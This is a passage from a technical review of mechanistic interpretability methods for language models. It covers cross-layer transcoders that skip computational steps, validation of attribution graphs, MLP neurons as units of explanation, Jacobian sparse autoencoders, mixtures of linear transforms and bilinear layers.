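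A lookup table is practical only when there are few combinations. An AND of 20 XORs is true for about a million input combinations, while the two-step circuit would need only 41 neurons. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impractical in larger problems, which could force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

The evidence from language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with matching setups. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer, so the imbalance came from the CLT rather than the activations it was trained on.

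They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. All layers contributed about equally to the top prediction with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with a CLT. Different groups had trained these transcoders, so other differences in training may also have affected the results. Shabalin and Piotrowski found another reason for caution in two CLTs, where the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93).

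The two methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, some features promote forms of "sell" and others promote present-tense verbs in general. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the general verb features, and it makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

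Lange and colleagues tested the verb features on other texts. The features fired on 11 of 20 generated prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Reversing the features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change occurred in a licence the researchers had invented. So the features aren't specific to the MIT licence, and their directions affect the model's output. But a direction that favours present-tense verbs could have this effect even if the model didn't normally use it as an intermediate step. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be right about this example and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding structure that isn't in the model.

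Some readers questioned whether the Boolean example matters if the CLT gets every answer right. One suggested testing the CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1, since a wrong mechanism matters mainly when it makes wrong predictions about new inputs. Lange agreed that this could be interesting but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two systems could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no test of their answers would tell them apart. The reader replied that this difference was not a concern unless it led to wrong predictions. Another reader argued that a one-layer CLT might be acceptable because one layer is enough to compute the function. Lange answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original network solved the problem, and the original used two steps.

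Which view is right depends on what the explanation is for. A lookup table is enough to predict the answers to the 16 inputs, but it doesn't show what would happen after removing e, or whether the model computed an intermediate result.

Researchers sometimes want a CLT to leave out steps. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path length from the prompt to the answer was 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of this difference may come from merging repeated copies of the same feature, such as the chain of Copenhagen features. Lange and colleagues suggest blocking the connection between the two layers in the original model to tell a repeated feature from a real intermediate step. The behaviour should survive if both layers add to the same feature independently, but fail if the second layer needs what the first computed.

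### Proposed repairs

Lange and colleagues think the most promising fix is to penalize each decoder vector separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers grows roughly as N instead of √N. They had not tested it, but a reader who had tried a similar penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to nearby layers. With 80 layers and a window of five, a CLT would need about 400 decoder matrices instead of 3,240, so training would take much less compute, but the CLT could still skip steps within the window.

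A sparsely connected CLT learns during training which earlier features each feature may take input from, and these connections stay the same for every text. It runs in two modes. In the first, features read the original model's residual stream, as in an ordinary CLT. In the second, they receive input only through the learned connections. Training rewards accurate predictions in both modes, agreement between them, and a small number of connections. The first mode is meant to stop the second from becoming a separate model that computes the outputs in its own way.

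An early experiment tested this method on Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. Allowing more connections reduced the prediction error, but it stayed high even with every connection allowed, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Many features never fired, though this also happened in the ordinary CLTs trained for comparison. With about 100 connections per working feature, many of the features and connections made sense, but it was unclear whether they were more informative than the largest connections in ordinary transcoders. The experimenter expected a clear improvement only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

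In principle, limiting connections discourages lookup tables, because a feature that recognises one complete combination in the Boolean network has to read all four inputs, while each neuron in the real first layer reads only two. However, the experiment did not limit any feature's connection to the token's starting vector, so a CLT could still skip steps by reading the token directly. The assumption that connections are sparse could also be wrong, since the trained networks that Newgas studied used every neuron for every AND.

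A different repair is to train transcoders to be accurate across a whole neighbourhood of inputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording a text. For transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, the average overlap was 0.57 (14 or 15 shared features) after one word was replaced with a synonym, and 0.31 (nine or ten shared features) after a language model rewrote the text. These changes don't necessarily reflect a flaw in the transcoders, because rewording may also change the model's own computation. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym changed the predicted next word 21% of the time.

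Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a transcoder's output can differ from the original layer's within such a neighbourhood. In GPT-2, the possible difference was larger in later layers. They then trained an SAE to reduce this kind of difference, which lowered the guaranteed limit by about 90%. But a transcoder with a smaller limit on output error may still use a different mechanism from the original layer, as the Boolean CLT shows.

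### Checking graphs in the original model

An attribution graph describes the transcoder substitute, so researchers have to test its explanation in the original model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of why predicting the model's normal outputs isn't enough. Two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. An explanation that includes only A predicts every normal output correctly, and so does one that includes only B. But if you set A to 1 when X is 0, the real output becomes 1, while the explanation based on B predicts 0.

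In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model, made corresponding changes in the original, and compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects, and larger cross-layer transcoders did slightly worse. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results. Claims about the direction of an effect over a few layers are therefore better supported than claims about its exact size or about effects much later in the model.

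Interventions on CLT features can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the outputs of layers 2 and 3, and the original layer 3 produces its 1 in response to the change from layer 2. If you add 1 at both layers, layer 3's output changes by 2, because the layer's own response is added to the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by calculating the changed MLP outputs in advance, holding them fixed up to a chosen layer, and letting later layers respond normally.

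However, this method can fail to detect a step that the CLT skips. In the Boolean network, fixing both layers' outputs to the CLT's predictions would seem to confirm that the inputs affect the answer directly. Changing only the first layer's output and letting the second layer recompute its own would reveal the missing step. Ameisen and colleagues also tend to change groups of features together and report the layer where the effect is largest, so their successful tests are stronger evidence for a graph's overall structure than for its individual arrows.

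Within those limits, the graphs are useful for finding hypotheses. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts of the graphs remain missing or uninterpretable. The best-supported claims describe specific effects, such as the finding that weakening the "Digital" features weakens the "DA" features in the acronym example. A missing intermediate feature is much weaker evidence that the model goes straight from the prompt to the answer, particularly in a CLT graph. Before drawing that conclusion, researchers should compare the graph with one from per-layer transcoders and block the layers in between to see whether the model still produces the answer.

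## Using the model's own neurons as the units of explanation

An MLP layer's own neurons do its computing, whereas a transcoder may compute the same outputs differently. Neurons also need no extra training, and together they leave no error term. Researchers mostly stopped using them as units of explanation because so many are polysemantic and because learned features did better in direct comparisons. Several recent studies argue that some of those comparisons were unfair to neurons and that researchers gave up on them too early.

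### Neurons on tests made for SAEs

Ye and colleagues applied SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, to the MLP neurons of five language models. They treated each neuron's activation as the value of a feature and its write vector as the feature's direction. They also tested a version that kept only the ten largest activations on each token, to make the neurons as sparse as learned features. The table shows some scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and for the neurons of a network with random weights. Higher is better except in the last row.

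| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten neurons per token | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activations from a written description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting known properties, such as sentiment | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Separating two correlated properties | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Splitting one concept over several features | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

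Ye and colleagues see no substantial difference between neurons and SAEs. But the random network also does quite well on the first two tests, and it beats the ten-neuron version on the second. So a near-tie on these tests is weak evidence that neurons are good units. SAEs lead most clearly in separating correlated properties, though Ye and colleagues found those scores highly unstable.

One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each type without knowing which type each unit was. The researcher saw a clear pattern in 14 of the ordinary neurons, 18 of the neurons limited to ten per token, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's advantage came from simple patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark.

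Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a larger comparison on 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and programming code. For each task, they looked for the single unit that best detected the property. In Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron clearly beat the best transcoder feature on 70 tasks and lost on 18. Neurons also had the higher average score in all nine pairs of models and transcoders tested. But a neuron can do well on such a task and still respond most strongly to something else, as happened with two-word phrases.

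### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for the units that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked units by estimated importance, kept the top ones at their normal activations and set the rest to their average activations. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating only the circuit removes that preference.

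Earlier studies compared SAE features with the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, which lie along the residual stream's arbitrary axes. The neurons' activations inside the layer, by contrast, have a privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used these activations instead, they found equally good circuits with about one hundredth as many units.

SAEs still had a small advantage, which came from how the researchers estimated importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence ("The secretary near the cars") to its value on the original, and averages the gradient over those steps. This requires several backward passes through the model, and the results can be noisy.

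Relevance patching (RelP) requires only one. It runs the model normally but calculates the gradient as if three things were constant: the attention weights, the scale factors of layer normalization, and the factor 1/(1 + e^(−g)) in each gated neuron. A unit's score is this gradient times its activation, or times the change in its activation between the two sentences.

The only nonlinear step left is the product of each neuron's gate and up readings. If both readings are 3, the activation is 0.95·3·3, or about 8.6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 8.6 for each, so the total is twice the activation. Ablating the inputs of an AND neuron one at a time double-counts in the same way. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step, so each reading is attributed 4.3 and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

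With RelP, about 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons gave near-perfect results on both tests. This is about as few units as an SAE circuit needs. The rankings use a modified gradient, but the tests ran on the original model.

A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the model's preference. Some neurons also have several meanings. One in layer 19 activates negatively on plural English subjects such as "they", which suits the task, and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to".

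### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One way to answer is to work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. RelP selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 of them that had informative descriptions written by a language model, and sorted these into six groups.

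| Group | Layers | Examples of what the neurons respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0, 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| State | 0–21 | "State" in English or in several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 3–20 | "Capital" in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 6, 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 17–23 | "Is" in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 30, 31 | Words ending in "un" |

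The "Dallas" neurons are not specific to Dallas, but both point to Texas, so together they can help activate the "Texas" neurons. The answer then depends on which state the question is about and on the request for a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, varying the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The "Austin" output therefore behaves like a conjunction of the state and the request for a capital, and later layers can change one part without changing the other.

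The evidence for the links between groups is weaker. The researchers measured how each intervention changed the answer, so the claim that the "Dallas" neurons activate the "Texas" neurons rests mainly on attribution scores. They also chose the strength of each intervention, from −4 to 4 times the normal activation, and no strength they tried for the "state" group changed the top answer. However, Anthropic researchers had previously found the same six groups with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Two such different methods would be unlikely to give the same intermediate steps if neither model used them.

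### How a circuit changes during training

A circuit that is small at the end of training may have started out larger. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject–verb agreement through the training of Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training and accuracy stayed high afterwards, but the neurons and attention heads responsible for agreement kept changing.

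To measure the size of the circuit, Yao and colleagues ranked neurons at the subject with RelP. They then estimated how many of the top neurons were needed to control at least half of the model's preference between verb forms. In Pythia 1B, this number fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and all 21 had been among the 42. By step 50,000 it had risen back to 41. In most runs of the smaller model, the number declined more clearly and levelled off about halfway through training. In two runs, it rose sharply when training became unstable.

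The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb also changed during training. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early on, but a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000. An explanation of one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for a later one that behaves the same way.

For the final version of Pythia 1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit by hand to 18 neurons and the head in layer 13. Ablating these removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb, compared with 83% when they ablated the head together with all of the roughly 115,000 neurons at the layers and positions they considered. Ablating the small circuit also removed 73% of the preference on sentences from Wikipedia.

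Ten of the neurons are active on plural subjects and strengthen the number information before the head moves it. The other eight come after the head and make the correct verb form more or less likely. But the circuit may not include the neurons that create the number feature. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject broke the model, and they suspect that this layer builds the feature.

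### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons are good units, transcoders might learn to copy them. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature when its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. They compare the encoder with the neuron's effective reading direction (W_up ± W_gate). In most transcoders, the features that pass form a separate cluster. Chance can't explain matches this close, because in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B, even the best match among 20,000 random directions would typically be below 0.1.

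The study examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows several of these transcoders at two-thirds of each model's depth, with a cutoff of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features, share of all features | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
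| Llama 3.2 1B (cross-layer) | 13.0% | 38.0% |

Neuron features are a minority in every dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found that only 3.2% of transcoder features had a cosine above 0.9 with any neuron's write vector, while 66% had no match above 0.3. They counted each feature once, regardless of how often it fired, and used a stricter cutoff.

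The figures in the table come from a depth where neuron features are common. Averaged over the second half of each model, with a cutoff of 0.7, neuron features' share of activations ranges from 14% to 59% and is above half for seven of the 13 transcoders. In the first half, it ranges from 10% to 46%. Neuron features are not exact copies of their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical one fires about a third as often as its neuron.

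### Whether the other features are real

In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian has a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's, and almost all of that comes from the neuron features. With only the other features, the similarity is about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the other features explain little of how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

But this test favours neuron features, because a layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. Suppose ten neurons with perpendicular read and write vectors always fire together with equal strength, and the model uses them as a single feature. Ten transcoder features that copied the neurons would match this part of the Jacobian perfectly. One feature for the whole group would have a similarity of only 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though it might be the better explanation.

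Another test is to retrain a transcoder from a different random start and see which features reappear. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and just under half were neuron features. Many of the features that matched no neuron stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

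The result was different for transcoders trained with JumpReLU, which lets the number of active features vary. Of about 262,000 features, 67,000 reappeared and only 13,000 were neuron features, so most of the stable features had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these unmatched features are. The unmatched features weaken the broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer.

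An MLP layer can closely approximate another layer's outputs without recovering most of its neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated MLP layers to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A copy of the same width recovered 73% of the original neurons. A copy one-eighth as wide recovered only 0.9% but explained about 85% of the variance in the output.

### Addition and line breaks again

Neuron features also appear in computations that researchers already understood. For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the sum as a set of angles. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected transcoder features in the same way, by how much of each decoder lies along the result directions. The three transcoders they tried had between 48 and 87 such features, most of them similar to one of the 28 neurons. Removing all 87 such features of the widest public transcoder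 from the MLP output lowered addition accuracy from 94% to 31%, almost as much as ablating the 28 neurons did.

Of these 87 features, 63 closely matched a neuron and 24 did not. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups did far more damage than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may serve as a backup for some of the information the 63 carry.

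The line-break experiment was a search for units in Gemma 3 4B that fire at particular positions in a line, using passages from *Pride and Prejudice* wrapped to fixed widths. Seven of the eight clearest transcoder features in layer 20 had a neuron that responded at about the same positions, though in one of those seven pairs the weights did not match. But a looser search across all layers found 142 features with a peak at some position, and only 27 of them were neuron features.

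### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reproduce a layer's output more accurately than a few of its neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons gives an error larger than the output's variance. Adding a trained linear map after the selected neurons reduces this error, but it remains well above the transcoder's. However, the model's next-word predictions are closer to the original model's with the selected neurons and map than with transcoders.

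Shabalin and Piotrowski take this to mean that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behaviour. However, they trained the linear map partly to match the model's predictions, while the transcoders only had to match each layer's output, so some of the advantage may come from this difference in training and not from the neurons.

Transcoders have a much clearer advantage on common two-word phrases. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test, the best single neuron for a phrase almost never responded most strongly to that phrase. The best transcoder feature did so for 75.6% of the phrases in Gemma 3 4B and 21.7% in Qwen 3 4B. A plain transcoder for Qwen reached only 2.6%, while the one that reached 21.7% had training that encouraged it to learn features at several levels of detail. So a transcoder can have dedicated phrase features, but this depends a lot on its training.

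Researchers can recover the information by reading several neurons at once. In Gemma, a linear readout of eight neurons ranked a text with the phrase above one without it about 98–99% of the time, almost as often as a readout of eight transcoder features. This is consistent with several neurons detecting a phrase together. On this account, a transcoder feature makes the phrase easier to find, but the model itself may not represent the phrase in a single unit.

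Transcoder features also stay interpretable over a wider range of activations than neurons do. A language model matched excerpts to neurons about as accurately as to transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons when they came from the whole range.

Neurons also seem to work less well as units in early layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the features in the first third of each model's layers. In the last third, they made up at least 40% for every transcoder except one (about 38%). Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons are more polysemantic, which would fit the phrase results. If so, neurons are least useful as units in the layers where the model does much of its combining of words.

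### "Red" as a combination of neurons

Some concepts may correspond to a small group of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three neurons there were active on the word, but none responds only to red. One fires on "red" and "transparent", another on colour words in general, and a third on similar-sounding words such as "red" and "ted". Attribution and ablation suggested that the first two together help the model predict "red".

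One of their transcoders had features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". The decoder of one such feature is approximately

0.49·w₁ + 0.40·w₂ + 0.21·w₃ + 0.18·w₄

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the write vectors of the three neurons above, in that order, and w₄ belongs to a weaker neuron for words such as "rid" and "rig". This sum has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the decoder, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. If the "red or transparent" neuron and the colour neuron are both active, the likely meaning is red. The concept is then in the combination, and a later neuron could read it by adding the two contributions and applying a threshold, as in an AND.

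The example doesn't show that the model uses "red" as a unit, because whether a clean "red" feature appeared depended on the choice of transcoder. In Google DeepMind's transcoder for the same layer, only neuron features appeared in the graph for this prompt, and one of them mixed "red" with "transparent", just as its neuron does.

Some broader evidence supports the idea of features made of a few neurons. In two ordinary transcoders for layer 22, the neuron closest to an active feature was among the layer's 128 most active about 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. At least one of the next three closest neurons was among them about 76% of the time. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder to build its features from at most four neurons each, the groups were no easier to recognise. A language model matched texts to the right group of nearby neurons 66% of the time,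 compared with 73% for an ordinary transcoder and 50% for guessing. Shabalin and Piotrowski also have no method yet for interpreting features spread across dozens or hundreds of neurons.

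## Describing the layer as a map from input features to output features

If hundreds of neurons help to produce a feature, labels for the individual neurons may not explain it. Another approach is to choose one set of features for the layer's input and another for its output, then describe how the layer turns the first into the second. A transcoder differs in that each of its features is both something the layer represents and a step in its computation.

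### Linear approximations at one input

The simplest link between the two sets is the layer's Jacobian, J. For an SAE feature in the layer's output with encoder vector e, it gives the vector

r(x₀) = J(x₀)ᵀ·e

For small changes near the input x₀, this vector works like the read vector of a single neuron. Researchers can compare it with token embeddings, attention head outputs or the features of an earlier SAE.

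An early study tried this on five features in small models with one or two layers. One feature seemed to respond only to the token for an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. That token's embedding had the largest overlap with r(x₀), but a Hindi letter also ranked highly. The feature did respond to the letter, though less strongly, and this response was not visible in the examples that activated the feature most.

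Other predictions were wrong. For a feature that fires at the end of words like "doesn't", the derivative suggested that attention was irrelevant, but swapping in the attention output from another text changed the activation by 1.12. In the two-layer model, moving the input gradually from an apostrophe's embedding towards the embedding of "VERY" first raised a feature's activation, as the derivative predicted, and then lowered it.

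The approximation depends heavily on x₀. For the feature in the two-layer model, the researchers computed r at 48 inputs, ranging from strong to weak activation. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.70 among the 24 strongest inputs, 0.31 among the 24 weakest, and 0.11 between the two groups. Averaging r over strong examples therefore gives a fairly stable description of what raises the feature once it is active, but a poor one of what would activate it.

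The connections were also dense. Of the 16,384 SAE features in the first layer, 512 had connections to this feature that were more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, about 370 would be that high, so no small group of inputs stood out.

### Training both dictionaries for sparse connections

Dense connections are no surprise, because the usual training of an SAE rewards it only for describing activations. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the input and output SAEs together and added a penalty on the connections between them. To get from input features to output features, you decode the input features into a vector, run the MLP layer on it and encode the result. If J_ij is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, the loss is

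MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²)·Σ_ij |J_ij|

The first two terms are the SAEs' mean squared errors on the layer's input x and output y. Each SAE keeps only its k largest activations.

The third term is smaller when the dictionary's input features align with the directions the layer responds to. Suppose an output feature responds to a single input direction of length one. If two perpendicular input features each lie at 45 degrees to that direction, the output feature's derivative with respect to each is about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. If one of them lies along the direction instead, the derivatives are 1 and 0, for a total of 1.

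With 32,000 input features and 32,000 output features, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token. But an entry can be nonzero only if both its input and output features are active, so with k = 32 active features on each side, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues also derived a fast formula for these entries. Training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on Pythia 70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary SAE.

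On Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the penalty made large Jacobian entries much rarer. At a moderate λ, the SAEs described activations only slightly less well, and their features scored about the same on interpretability as before. At higher λ, quality fell, almost entirely in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason open.

They repeated the experiment on models with random weights, because earlier work had found that ordinary SAEs get similar interpretability scores on random and trained models. The Jacobians were sparser in trained models, with or without the penalty, and the penalty made a bigger difference in trained models. Training the model therefore seems to produce some of the sparse structure. But dictionary training could still have favored features that made the connections look sparse, so a short list of inputs isn't necessarily the list the model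 uses.

A derivative describes only small changes, so another test used a large one. It subtracted 1 from the activation of an input feature, where a typical value is 2.5, and for 97.7% of feature pairs the size of the output change nearly matched the derivative. This is compatible with the layer being nonlinear, because a function can be linear in each input and still combine them. For example, the product f₁·f₂ is linear in f₁ when f₂ is fixed, with slope f₂, so the connection from f₁ to the output can be strong on one text and absent on another. The test used only features that were already active, so it doesn't show what happens when a new one switches on.

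The method handles one plain MLP layer at a time. Farnik and colleagues expect it to extend easily to gated layers. They found the feature pairs with the largest derivatives generally interpretable, but thought that explaining what such a pair means was a subtle problem.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

Some computations are easier to describe as one operation on many inputs than as a list of connections. Lindsey and colleagues designed mixtures of linear transforms (MOLTs) for this purpose. A MOLT predicts an MLP layer's output as

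f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t·x − b_t)·U_t·V_t·x

Each term is a transform. The factor φ(e_t·x − b_t) is a gate that determines whether the transform is active and how strongly. V_t reads several numbers from the residual stream, and U_t turns them into a vector to write back. The transform's rank is the number of independent numbers that can pass through it. An active transcoder feature always writes along the same direction, but the direction a transform writes along can change with the input. The sparsity penalty multiplies each gate by the overall size of the matrix U_t·V_t.

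Addition shows why this might help. The transcoder-style features in Claude 3.5 Haiku included lookup-table entries for particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9. Suppose the model represents the last digits as ten angles, 36° apart. Adding 9 rotates the digit by 324°, taking 6 (216°) to 5 (180°) and 2 (72°) to 1 (36°). One transform could use a gate to detect a final 9 in the second number and a matrix to rotate the first number's last digit. Ten such transforms would cover all 100 pairs of digits, and each rotation needs only rank 2. Barez and colleagues also use modular addition as an example, and describe the method as a shift from extracting features to extracting transformations.

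A rotation can be a compact description of what a layer does without being the mechanism. For example, the addition neurons in Llama don't seem to use one of the numbers being added to select an operation to apply to the other.

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks. For each transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of 128, eight of 64 and sixteen of 32. MOLTs predicted a middle layer's output much more accurately than transcoders with the same numbers of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLT beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features.

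The comparison favours MOLTs because it counts each active transform as one unit. The average rank in this mix is about 83, and a transform of that rank has roughly as many parameters as 83 transcoder features. A researcher therefore has much more to interpret in ten active transforms than in ten active features. Lindsey and colleagues also say that poor tuning may have made the largest transcoders perform worse.

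MOLTs also matched the original layer's Jacobian better than transcoders did in a test on an 18-layer model, as expected from the rank limit on transcoders. A better match for the whole layer doesn't show that each transform corresponds to a step in the model's computation.

It is fairly easy to tell when a transform is active. For example, one high-rank transform responds to full stops and another to Spanish text. It is harder to work out what the transforms do. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and listed the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but the lists were difficult to interpret, probably because of interference weights.

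Lindsey and colleagues had more success with individual prompts, where they labelled the arrows of an attribution graph with the transforms that carried them. Some transforms performed recognisable operations, but many arrows went through transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant" and have no clear role. In another case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the transform's label added nothing to the explanation. The researchers present all of these results as preliminary.

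They also suggest, though they had not tried it, that a common feature followed by a common transform might describe a concept too rare for an SAE to have a feature for it.

### Experts that share their weights

A mixture of full-rank transforms would have far too many parameters. MOLTs solve this with low ranks, while the Mixture of Decoders, from *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* by Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), shares parameters between the transforms, which it calls experts:

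MxD(x) = Σ_n a_n(x)·W_n·z(x), with W_n = diag(c_n)·D

Here z(x) is a dense hidden layer as wide as the original MLP's, and only a few of the gates a_n are nonzero. Each expert rescales the rows of a shared matrix D by its own vector c_n. If c_n contains no zeros, W_n has the same rank as D. For GPT-2 small, 21,490 separate matrices would have about 51 billion parameters, but D and all the vectors c_n together have 19 million.

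Because D is the same for every expert, the whole sum simplifies to

MxD(x) = (Σ_n a_n(x)·c_n) ⊙ (D·z(x))

The second factor is an ordinary dense MLP layer, and the experts only scale its output coordinates, which helps explain why the method predicts so well. In tests on 108 layers of four models with up to 3 billion parameters, it gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than transcoders or skip transcoders. Oldfield and colleagues also found its experts competitive with other methods' features on 34 tests of detecting properties and steering the model.

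The hidden layer z is dense and nonlinear, so a list of active experts leaves much of the computation unexplained. The experts also rescale the output along the residual stream's axes, which are arbitrary. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their own low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but they say the comparison needs more work.

An ordinary gated neuron is a small transform, with a gate and a map of rank one. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built a language model on this idea, so it needs no replacement layer. A separate gating network chooses eight neurons from a large pool in each of several parallel channels, and the chosen neurons are purely linear. The choice of neurons evidently supplies enough nonlinearity, since perplexity in models with 1.2 billion parameters was 18.2 with linear neurons and between 20.6 and 21.1 when Schug applied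 a standard nonlinearity to them.

The evidence on interpretability comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, in which Schug compared tokens by the neurons the network selected for each. The closest matches for the name "Max" were other names, and those for "dog" included other animals, but "wore" had no close or meaningful matches. Schug also copied gate values from one prompt into another, for example from "The turtle was" into a sentence about a different noun, and concluded that the selected neurons play a causal role in recalling facts.

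### Bilinear layers

Without the gate's nonlinearity, a gated layer becomes a bilinear layer:

B(x) = P·((W·x) ⊙ (V·x))

Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs, and the weights specify exactly how much each product contributes. Take an output direction u, such as the encoder vector of an SAE feature. Let w_a and v_a be the read vectors of neuron a, and p_a the overlap between u and its write vector. Then

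u·B(x) = Σ_a p_a·(w_a·x)·(v_a·x) = xᵀ·Q·x, where Q = Σ_a p_a·w_a·v_aᵀ

Q is called the interaction matrix. Its entry in row j and column k multiplies x_j·x_k, which is the same as x_k·x_j, so only the sum of the two matching entries matters. Averaging Q with its transpose therefore changes nothing in the output, and it makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q_i of length one with real eigenvalues λ_i, which gives

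u·B(x) = Σ_i λ_i·(q_i·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, with no products between different ones.

For example, two neurons could compute (x₁ + x₂)·x₁ and x₁·x₁, with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −1. Neither is an AND, but their difference is x₁·x₂. The symmetric interaction matrix has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue ½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½.

| x₁ | x₂ | Contribution of (1, 1)/√2 | Contribution of (1, −1)/√2 | Output |
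|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

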